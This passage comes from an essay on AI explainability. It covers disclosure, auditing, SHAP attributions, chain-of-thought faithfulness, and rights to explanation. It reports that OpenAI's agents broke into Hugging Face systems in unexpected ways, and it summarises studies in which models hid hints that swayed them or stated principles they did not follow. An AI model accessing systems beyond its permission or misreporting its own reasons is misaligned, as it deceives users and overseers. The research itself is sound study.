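The comparison can't show how much of a closed model outsiders could explain. The strongest closed models are more capable than the open ones and may be harder to study, so researchers with access to their weights might learn less from them than they have from Llama or Qwen.

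### Objections to more disclosure

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people can see inside a system without understanding it or being able to change it. Publishing information may achieve nothing if the people who receive it have no power to act on it. They also warn that an organisation can release so much material that readers miss the important parts. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 was about 120 pages long, for instance, yet the company earned only 3 of the 34 upstream points for that model.

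Software makes the volume of information less of a problem than it was when Ananny and Crawford wrote. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for information about the six companies that hadn't sent reports. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found for 8. Experts still had to discard material that only looked relevant. A search tool can't find what a company never published, and it doesn't give the refused applicant any power over the bank.

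Disclosure can also turn into a formality. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took part in the 2025 Index, and all finished between fourth and eighth place. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but see little benefit in reaching the top.

The security objection is more serious, because a detailed account of how a company protects its weights could help a thief. But eight of the 13 companies published enough about this to earn the point, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. The weights are riskier to share. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work at the company's offices, or run their experiments through an interface that never gives them a copy of the weights. This would let a few outsiders study a closed model in detail, though the public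 would have to trust their account of it.

### The auditors that six companies have promised

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Under the accord, each company sets up internal controls, an independent external auditor assesses whether they work, and a committee of the company's board evaluates the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

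Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

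It isn't entirely clear what the auditors will do. Under the accord, they will assess a company's controls, which they could do largely by reading procedures and checking that staff follow them. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that their job is to "monitor model safety", which would require testing the models. The controls are supposed to ensure that models don't get into computer systems "in unexpected ways", as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. An auditor who reads only the procedures could easily miss such a danger.

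None of the dated commitments covers what the auditors may see, and none requires a company to publish the auditors' findings. The companies choose their own auditors. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump told reporters that it was very hard to "get into these models" because they were so complex. Complexity makes an auditor's work harder, but METR's investigation of OpenAI didn't depend on looking inside the model.

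## What explanations do for the people who receive them

Auditors could study the bank's loan network for months without the refused applicant learning anything from it. She is more likely to get an explanation, such as a list of the answers that counted against her or a paragraph from a chatbot. The explanation may be wrong about what the network did, and even a correct one may not help her, or the loan officer who reads it, do anything better.

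### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP is a popular way to produce such a list. It takes the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score, often the average, and divides it among her answers. Suppose for simplicity that the network uses only her debts and her missed payments, and that its scores depend on which of them it knows:

| What the network knows | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
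| Debts only | 0.40 |
| Missed payments only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.80 |

If we reveal her debts first, they add 0.10 and the missed payments then add 0.40. In the other order, the missed payments add 0.20 and the debts then add 0.30. SHAP averages the two orders, so it attributes 0.20 to her debts and 0.30 to her missed payments, which add up to the full difference of 0.50. With twenty inputs there are over a million combinations of known and unknown answers, so the software usually uses a sample of them.

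A network can't run with an answer missing, so the software has to fill in something, and the result depends on what it fills in. If the applicant owes €20,000, her debts count against her when the software fills in €10,000 and in her favour when it fills in €30,000. Or suppose the network uses her postcode but not her birthplace. If the software changes only the birthplace, birthplace gets no share of the score. But if it fills in only combinations of answers that are common in real data, birthplace may get a share, because it helps to predict the postcode.

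Other methods measure how much a tiny change in an input would move the score. If she owes so much that another euro makes no difference, such a method will assign her debts no importance, while SHAP may attribute most of the score to them.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that popular explanation methods often disagree, and that their users have no established way to choose between them. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a comparison of six methods found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable. (A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the inputs in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.) But the paper argues that most of these disagreements aren't contradictions, because the methods calculate different things. On this view, a disagreement is informative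 only if the methods share the same reference point and the same way of filling in answers. Some of the conflicting explanations that *Brokerage in the Black Box* treats as a sign of lasting opacity may therefore be correct answers to different questions.

That won't reassure the applicant. A bank could try several methods and reference points and send her the list that looks best, and every number in it might still be correct. She would at least need to know whom the bank compared her with.

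### Whether language models report their real reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this "chain of thought" shows how the model reached its answer, researchers often plant a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an extra line. One such line, used in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), tells the model that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, so the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

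In 2025, Anthropic researchers used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young then ran similar tests on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Their acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. This range is too wide for one figure to describe language models in general. Rates also differed by up to 12.9 percentage points depending on which of three methods was used to classify the same cases.

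Young's keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that the answers omit more because they are shorter. Either way, someone who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint, and several companies now show users only a summary of the reasoning.

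*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) concludes that a model's written reasoning isn't an explanation unless someone verifies it, and that it may give people a false sense of transparency. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replies that the reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. This is plausible, because a hint might make a model reconsider an option and find good reasons for it. But if a model's account of its decision about an applicant omits the influence of her birthplace, the account could be otherwise accurate and still hide the one thing she had a right to complain about.

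Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them, though less of it in models trained to reason at length. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use and then edited the prompts to find the cause. For instance, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They also cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hint tests but by only 2 on more general questions, so a model that does well with hints may not be much more truthful elsewhere.

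### Predicting a model from its explanations

A different test is whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. Other language models then had to predict the answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the first model's explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

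gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise in accuracy from 80% to 84% is a gain of 0.04/0.20, or 20%. Explanations from the 18 models produced gains of 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

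Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

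Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that explanations helped human participants too, in a study of GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. It's less clear whether the problem will shrink as models improve. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer to it would change. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points each time model size doubled, but Mayne and colleagues saw no clear trend with size among closed models.

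Some false explanations are easy to expose. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between short profiles of films and people, then name what was missing from a profile they had rejected. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. An applicant who gets such a complaint can point to the fact on her form. If the fact really is missing, though, adding it may not help her. In one set of models, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a second set didn't clearly show the same effect.

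### What explanations do for people who make decisions

Most experiments on people concern someone in the loan officer's position, who decides with a model's advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats. In the main comparison, everybody with a model saw the same flats and the same predictions. Only some also saw the formula behind the predictions, and the model used either two inputs or eight.

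People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. In the first experiment, their confidence in the model was also a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than that of people who had the eight-input model without its formula. Yet they followed the model's advice no more closely. This made them less accurate than they could have been, because the model was better than they were on ordinary flats.

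The model's formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the model greatly overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though it showed the cause. A second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result. In the third, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with the formula became better at correcting it. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual flats almost removed the difference.

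So the formula probably distracted people from the flat itself. A bank could have its loan officer judge an application before seeing the score, or it could flag unusual applicants. The participants were members of the public who had practised on a few flats, and an experienced officer might do better. The results also help explain the survey by Bell and colleagues, in which people were no better at predicting readable models than black boxes. In the flat-price experiments, a formula with two inputs helped people predict the model, but those who saw all eight inputs did worst. A model that experts call readable may still be too complex for most readers.

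The best summary of later experiments is a meta-analysis. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on tasks where people choose between fixed categories:

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations against no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 |
| AI advice with explanations against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 |

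If performance follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 70th percentile. An effect of 0.09 would move them to about the 54th. Even 0.09 may be too high, because the weakest studies reported the largest benefits. In studies with a low risk of bias, adding explanations had an effect of 0.05, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lists of important inputs, similar past cases and descriptions of what would change the outcome did not differ significantly in how much they helped.

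Explanations can change people's behaviour even when their average effect on accuracy is small. Suppose an AI gives good advice in 80 cases and bad advice in 20. If explanations persuade people to accept four more pieces of good advice and four more pieces of bad advice, their accuracy stays the same, but they miss more of the AI's mistakes. Cau and Spano examined both accuracy and this kind of over-reliance in two experiments, one on loan approval and one on screening job candidates. The AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of the results. A bank that shows its loan officers a confidence figure should therefore make sure the figure is reliable before working on the style of the explanation.

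*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites another meta-analysis, in which people and AI together did no better on average than the better of the two alone. It argues that researchers have paid too little attention to what people learn while working with an AI. Haag's meta-analysis can't settle this, because it covers only accuracy and leaves out studies that gave explanations after a task to help people with later ones.

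These studies don't test what an explanation does for a refused applicant. She may want to correct an error, appeal, or improve her chances next time. A description of what would have changed the outcome could help her with all three, even though it had no measurable effect on decision-makers' accuracy. Researchers could test this by giving reasons to half of a group of wrongly refused applicants and counting how many in each half get the decision reversed. Even if the reasons made no difference, applicants might still deserve them as a matter of respect.

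### What people say they want

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry spent five days considering whether AI should explain its decisions if that makes them less accurate. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes the three systems the jurors chose between. System A was less accurate than a human expert but gave a full explanation, System B was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation, and System C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

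| Use | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought that accuracy would save lives and kidneys. One compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls were drawn. In recruitment, they doubted that there was a single best candidate, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and wanted people to be able to challenge decisions.

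The medical and non-medical cases also differed in who gave evidence. The jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney, but their witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems, not people who would be assessed by them, which may have influenced the votes. The organisers had also built the trade-off into the question. In criminal justice, where jurors most wanted explanations, providing them may involve little loss of accuracy, since Rudin's three rules predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS.

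Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,475 people in the United States and Britain across seven studies. When explanations involved no trade-off, people wanted them, especially for important decisions. On a five-point scale of how much explanations mattered, the median rating was 5 for parole decisions and 2 for software that organises photographs. In an experiment that varied the details of each case, higher stakes raised the rating by 0.85 points, and scarcity of what the AI was allocating raised it by 0.49.

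When people had to choose between accuracy and explanation, they leaned towards accuracy, slightly more so when the stakes were high. In the largest study, with 1,344 Americans, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the scale, and the stakes made very little difference. The ends of the scale were also unrealistic, since one described an AI that explained everything but was "not at all accurate".

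The preference for accuracy in high-stakes cases may not contradict the jurors' votes on criminal justice, because Nussberger and colleagues offered the trade-off only for vaccines, hurricane rescue, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights. Whether people favor accuracy or explanation may depend on the kind of decision as well as its importance. A kidney patient mostly wants an accurate match, whereas someone whom the police judge likely to reoffend may want to dispute that judgment. Both studies predate the widespread use of chatbots, so opinions may have changed.

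People who give up an explanation in exchange for accuracy have to trust whoever tells them that the trade-off exists. Nussberger and colleagues recall a failure during the Covid-19 pandemic, when a system put administrators ahead of frontline health workers for vaccines. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

Surveys and juries can show a government which policies people would accept, but they can't establish what it owes someone who disagrees with the majority. Although 33 of the 36 jurors chose the unexplained system for matching kidneys, 13 thought it at least fairly important for the individual to get an explanation. A patient the system passes over might well agree with those 13.

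## Moral arguments about who is owed an understanding

Philosophers have argued for a duty to explain mostly on behalf of the people a system judges and, more recently, the public. A refused benefit claim is a better test of these arguments than the bank loan, because the claimant can't apply to another welfare agency.

Suppose the agency pays a benefit for any fortnight in which a person earns less than €700. A neural network reads sixty facts from each claim and estimates the chance that the claimant doesn't qualify, and the agency refuses every claim that scores above 0.8. A fruit picker claims in winter, when she has no work. Her claim scores 0.86, and the agency tells her she doesn't qualify. When she asks why, the agency asks the company that built the network, and the company replies, truthfully, that nobody knows.

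### Different questions about the same refusal

Zednik argues that people with different jobs around a system need to know different things about it. To sort these out, he borrows a set of questions that the vision scientist David Marr asked about the brain. For the refused claim, they come out roughly like this:

| Question | Who mostly asks it | What an answer would cover |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | The clerk who enters claims | Which facts go in and which number comes out |
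| Why does it do that? | The claimant, the official who acts on the score, the inspector | What in her circumstances the network treats as a sign that she doesn't qualify |
| How does it do that, and where? | The company's engineers | Which internal steps lead to 0.86, and which parts of the network carry them out |

Zednik observes that a question about why a network produced an output is often about the world the network learned from, so the explanation need not come from inside the network. He retells a probably apocryphal story about a network that was supposed to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones but had learned to recognise the weather. A tank crew that knew this would know not to trust the network, even without knowing any of its weights. Similarly, the fruit picker might only need to learn that the network treats irregular earnings as a bad sign.

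Zednik finds it reasonable that she can't also demand to know how the network calculates her score, because she owns her data but the company owns the processes that handle them. Ownership may explain why the company can keep its methods from competitors, but it doesn't settle what the agency owes someone it has refused. Sometimes nobody can explain why she was refused without first working out how the network calculated her score.

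Müller thinks the whole worry about opacity comes from the human practice of explaining and justifying decisions, which is why a refused applicant wants a justification as well as a cause. "Your score rose because your earnings vary" gives a cause, but it justifies the refusal only if the agency is entitled to refuse people whose earnings vary. Müller adds that people want whoever uses the software, rather than the software itself, to be able to explain their decisions, so the duty to explain falls on the agency.

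This account fits the benefit claim well, but it doesn't cover every worry about opacity. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators wanted to know why, mainly to prevent it from happening again, and nobody expected a justification.

### The person refused

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) gives the most developed argument for such a right. She starts from Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which officials arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without ever telling him the charge. He can't defend himself, and he couldn't have stayed out of trouble, because he never learns the rules. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. People exercise it by influencing what the rules will be, planning their lives around existing rules, and making officials correct mistakes.

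Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, and usefulness alone doesn't justify such a limit. It has to protect an important and widespread interest against a real threat, and do so better than the alternatives would, without imposing burdens that people could reasonably object to. She thinks explanations pass this test in institutions that people can't avoid and where some people have authority over others. Welfare agencies clearly qualify, and private institutions can too if they distribute something as important as credit.

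Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of unfair treatment is no substitute for an explanation. Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him, and he learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father, and they couldn't tell from a red score alone that anything was wrong. They would also need to know why the employer thought the test mattered.

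Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to state their rules, the reasons for those rules, and what people generally have to do to meet them, but she doesn't ask them to reconstruct each decision. Many people couldn't use even this information on their own, so she also wants them to have free help from experts, like the caseworkers who used to help people in Indiana. After the state automated its welfare system, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to find out which form they had forgotten to sign.

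An Australian case shows how much people can learn from a program's general rule. The government used a program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose the fruit picker earns €1,600 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. A program like this would record €800 for every fortnight, above her agency's limit of €700, and classify her as ineligible all year. In fact she qualified for 13 of the 26 fortnights. Once campaigners in Australia had publicised the method, people could challenge their debts without learning how the program had handled their own files.

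But somebody had written that formula, so there was a rule to publish. For neural networks, Vredenburgh suggests explaining a simpler model that imitates the network, a technique she calls cheap. But the simpler model can misrepresent the network, and she herself says that false explanations are useless or harmful. She argues that when the stakes are high and a decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement, the right rules out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to learn how to follow the rules. For jobs and other competitive benefits, she would accept vaguer explanations as long as all the competitors are equally well placed.

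Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases there is no such right. They consider several versions, including a right to an explanation of one bureaucratic decision and a right to an account of the whole system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people need. The fruit picker, for instance, needs her money, and an official who reviews her claim afresh might get it to her sooner than any account of the network would. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think this happens too rarely to support a right.

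The point about better alternatives is good, but the point about rarity is weaker. Suppose the agency refuses 10,000 claims a year and 500 of those refusals are mistakes. A fresh review would catch 400 of them, and only an explanation would reveal the other 100. Nobody can identify those 100 people in advance, so the agency can protect them only by explaining all 10,000 refusals. Whether the agency should do so depends on how much an explanation costs and how much harm a wrongful refusal does, but it probably should when the benefit pays someone's rent.

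Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of a right to explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions elsewhere in public policy. This objection is weak against Vredenburgh's argument, which applies to any opaque bureaucracy, whether or not it uses computers.

Cordasco and Véliz make a narrower objection in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. An explanation helps people stand up for themselves only if it is true and they can check it. But in some decisions, the decision-maker has to discover the criteria along the way, and requiring full, checkable explanations would make those decisions worse. They conclude that self-advocacy can't support a general right to an explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may support one in particular cases. This seems right about choosing a novelist for a prize, but it has little force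 in the fruit picker's case, because the law fixed the criterion for her benefit before she applied.

Kroll, who argued that no system is wholly inscrutable, rejects individual rights to explanation for a different reason. He thinks they miss harms to groups and don't change who holds power. Suppose the agency truthfully tells each refused claimant that a payslip was missing. If the network ignores missing payslips in office workers' claims but not in seasonal workers' claims, none of these explanations will reveal the disparity.

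Vredenburgh partly anticipates this objection. An advocate who handles hundreds of cases could notice the pattern, and Vredenburgh would require decision-makers to justify a procedure once such a pattern appears. She also agrees that an explanation is useless to someone who can't appeal, so she treats the right as one of several that people need together. Kroll's objection is therefore a good reason to add to the letters rather than stop sending them. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, add that people who want to contest a decision need its rationale, which a description of the system won't give them.

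### People who rely on the system

The official who signs the refusal also has a claim to understand the system. Some philosophers would deny this because they think she is justified in following any system that is accurate enough. Alex London, for example, points out that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, replies that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because people may follow it at the wrong times. In one experiment he cites, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with advice from an AI that was right 86% of the time, because they mostly ignored the advice when they disagreed with it. In another, 181 professional recruiters did worse with a more accurate system than with a less accurate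 one, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

So the official needs a way to tell when to overrule the network. Buijsman admits that today's explanation techniques do little to help with this, as many experiments have found. A list of the kinds of claim the network often gets wrong, and enough time to use it, might help her more.

*The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) treats making algorithms explicable as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it. Its case doesn't depend entirely on accuracy, because it argues that explicability serves the autonomy of decision-makers as well as the trust of the people they decide about. For example, an official who has to defend a score without understanding it takes the blame for someone else's judgment or for an algorithm's output.

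Customers of a private service have a different kind of claim, which depends on what they agreed to. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, argue that businesses owe people explanations as a matter of trust. They deny that clicking "agree" completes a customer's consent, especially if the company later uses the data for something else. Müller's argument makes this duty harder to satisfy, because if a company's own analysts can't know what a system might work out from a customer's data, they can't tell her what she is consenting to. The company might solve that problem by collecting less data, but not by explaining more.

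### The public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that citizens are entitled to know how a benefits agency makes decisions, even if they never claim a benefit. He defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution works. Governing gives some people power over others, which conflicts with freedom and equality unless those in power follow proper procedures and have the right to rule. Lazar adds a publicity requirement, which is that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether both conditions hold. They can't do so unless those in power explain how they make decisions.

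The duty Lazar describes is owed to the community, so it doesn't depend on anyone having suffered a wrong. It would hold even if the agency used the network for good purposes. It also doesn't require every citizen to understand the network, since a few competent people could check on behalf of the rest. But they would need a lot of information. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises the argument as saying that those who govern with such systems must show that the training data are appropriate evidence, that the process is robust, and that it makes the right decisions for the right reasons.

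The last of these is the most demanding. The agency could publish error rates for every group without knowing why the network scores people as it does. If "right reasons" means the actual steps inside a large network, few public bodies could meet the requirement today. If it means the agency's reasons for trusting the network with this task, any competent agency could meet it. But the public still might not learn why fruit pickers score so high.

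Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, also treats opacity as a defect of legitimacy, but defines power as legitimate if the people under it widely believe that its holders exercise it rightfully. People who can't see the reasons for a decision will find it arbitrary even when it is correct, and they may resist it. Abiri suggests that an agency could publish stable principles for the whole system, send short letters in plain language when a decision matters, and let people request a review. Abiri doesn't think the agency must also be able to trace how the system produced every output.

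These proposals are sensible, and an agency could adopt all of them next year. But people's beliefs about legitimacy are a doubtful guide to what they are owed. Abiri cites research in China in which public, consistently applied rules made people see policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate. A friendly letter giving a false reason might satisfy the fruit picker too. Abiri calls this danger "legitimacy-washing". Lazar's version handles it better because he requires justified understanding, not just the feeling of having understood.

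### Whether companies govern

Lazar thinks that companies govern too. Otherwise, his argument wouldn't apply to most learned systems. A social media company decides what hundreds of millions of people may post and what they are likely to see, and it enforces those decisions. Each decision may matter little to the person it affects, but together they shape public debate. Lazar also points out that the head of the company behind COMPAS could influence bail decisions across the United States by telling engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness. Previously, anyone who wanted that much influence had to go through legislatures and courts.

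Taken literally, though, Lazar's definition also covers a tennis club that enforces a dress code. The club doesn't owe the nation an explanation, because members can leave and nobody needs to belong. Vredenburgh's emphasis on institutions that people can't avoid helps exclude such cases. One bank among twenty hardly governs the people it refuses. But if all twenty buy their scores from the same vendor, an applicant whom one bank refuses will probably be refused by the others too, and the vendor has something close to a government's power over her. Vredenburgh also argues that if banks had to use several different scoring models, people would have less need for a personal explanation of any one model.

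By this test, the largest chatbot companies fall in between. They decide which questions their models will refuse, and more than a billion people now use AI. But users can switch to a rival or run an open-weight model, at least while the rivals' rules differ.

Explanation alone wouldn't give such a company the right to govern. In *Lecture I* (2024), Lazar argues that, outside rare emergencies, the community must authorise this right through democratic procedures. Abiri similarly argues that Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, can improve how Meta uses its power but can't establish why Meta should have it.

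### Regulators, scientists and developers

Regulators and judges need to understand the network because other people rely on them to check it, not because they have a personal stake in the fruit picker's claim. This role justifies giving them more information than the public gets, since they can promise to keep trade secrets and personal records confidential. It also limits what they can ask for. An inspector who investigates discrimination against seasonal workers needs the agency's past decisions and the chance to run test claims, but she may not need the company's plans for its next product.

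A scientist who wants to study a private model could appeal to the norms of science, which require researchers to let others check their results. Under these norms, a company that publishes a scientific claim, such as a discovery about its own model or a high score on a test, owes other researchers what they need to repeat the work. If it publishes nothing, the norms don't entitle them to study its model, just as they don't entitle chemists to a perfume maker's recipe.

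Public risk is a better basis, because it applies whether or not the company publishes. If a model could help someone attack a power grid, the people who depend on the grid have an interest in someone independent examining the model. But then the claim belongs to the public, and the scientists act on its behalf. The company could satisfy that claim by admitting a few qualified researchers under a duty of confidentiality, and it could turn away someone who was only curious about how the model writes poetry. Scientists who want to study the agency's network have a stronger case, since the agency uses it to exercise public power.

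Developers mostly have a duty to understand their systems. Zednik notes that engineers who don't know which internal variables connect inputs to outputs can't efficiently correct a system that discriminates. Buijsman adds that if they don't know why a system made a mistake, they may only be able to retrain it and hope that fixes the problem. But customers also owe developers information. The company can't see which refusals officials later reversed unless the agency tells it, and without those records it may never learn that the network fails seasonal workers.

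### Two sceptical replies

John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics of opaque systems apply a double standard. People usually accept the reasons a caseworker gives for doubting a claim, even though these may not be her real reasons. Zerilli and colleagues think it is therefore unfair to hold a network to a higher standard by demanding an account of its neurons.

This point about neurons is right, and it is a good reason not to give the fruit picker a circuit diagram as an explanation. Zednik replies that Zerilli and colleagues overlook how many different people need to understand a system, and for what purposes. Buijsman argues that even imperfect human reasons are useful, because other people can judge whether they are good ones. For example, if a caseworker says she refused the claim because of last summer's wages, her manager can tell her that the rule concerns this fortnight's wages.

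A prejudiced caseworker also affects only her own clients, and their appeals go to somebody with different prejudices, whereas the network applies the same mistake to every claim in the country. In any case, asking more of human decision-makers would remove the double standard, and Vredenburgh would welcome that.

Maya Krishnan doubts that there is a single black box problem for explanations to solve. As Buijsman describes her argument, people run together three problems:

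- They want to be justified in relying on a system, for which a good record is enough.
- They want to prevent discrimination, which they can detect by comparing outcomes.
- They want to know what to do when they disagree with the system, for which it may be enough to know which features it considered.

Buijsman doubts the last of these, because people who see a list of important features rarely make better decisions.

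Krishnan is right that "explain the black box" is too vague a demand, and Zednik's separate questions support her. But a good record justifies the agency's policy of using the network better than it justifies any particular refusal. If 500 of the 10,000 refusals are mistakes, 95% of the refusals are correct. The agency can cite that figure to everyone it refused, but it doesn't help the 500 people who were refused by mistake.

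### When nobody knows

The company's answer doesn't free the agency of all obligation, because the agency could have chosen another way of deciding claims. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But a man who sells the same car to two buyers still owes something to the one who goes without, even though he can't deliver it to both. If the agency can't explain why it refused the fruit picker's claim, it owes her a new decision from someone who can explain it.

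Someone also usually knows, or can find out, part of the reason for a score. The company can't say which calculation produced 0.86, but it knows which old decisions it trained the network on. The agency can enter her claim again with steady earnings and see whether the score falls. It should do at least this much before telling her that no explanation exists.

Another reason not to let the network refuse benefits by itself is that the agency may turn down an applicant only if she earned too much. If the agency can't say that she did, it has no ground for refusing her, however reliable the network is. Medicine is different, because a patient is entitled to good treatment whether or not anyone can explain the diagnosis.

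Buijsman proposes a way to keep some of the benefits of an opaque system without letting it refuse anyone. He takes it from a health insurer that Zerilli and colleagues describe. The insurer's AI system pays claims when its confidence is high, and employees decide the rest without seeing its advice. Suppose the welfare agency did this with 30,000 claims. The network might approve 18,000, and officials might approve 5,000 of the rest and refuse 7,000. Each person refused would have a named official who could give reasons, and the fruit picker would probably be among the 5,000 the officials approved.

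This arrangement answers most of her complaint, but the network's output still determines who has to wait. Officials may also guess that any claim that reaches them is suspicious. If seasonal workers wait six weeks for an official while office workers get their money the next day, the agency still has to explain the delay, even if it eventually decides every claim correctly.

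## What the law grants, and to whom

If the welfare agency were in the European Union, the fruit picker would have a legal right to an explanation, because a computer alone refused her claim. Other laws give information to regulators, researchers, businesses or the public. They differ considerably in what counts as an explanation, and few provide for cases where nobody has an explanation.

### The dispute over "meaningful information"

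The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them. If a computer alone makes a decision about them that has legal or similarly serious effects, Article 15 also lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information when they obtain the data. Article 22 usually lets people contest such a decision and have a human review it.

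The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 but in none of these articles. The recital says that people should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision. Recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, help courts interpret its articles but don't create duties by themselves.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) concluded in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR gives people only a limited right to be informed. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining one decision. The bank might say that its network considers debts and missed payments, or tell the applicant that her two missed payments led to the refusal. Articles 13 and 14 normally apply before any decision, so they can only require the general explanation. Article 15 uses the same words, so Wachter and colleagues read it the same way. They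 also pointed out that lawmakers had considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text but left it in the recital.

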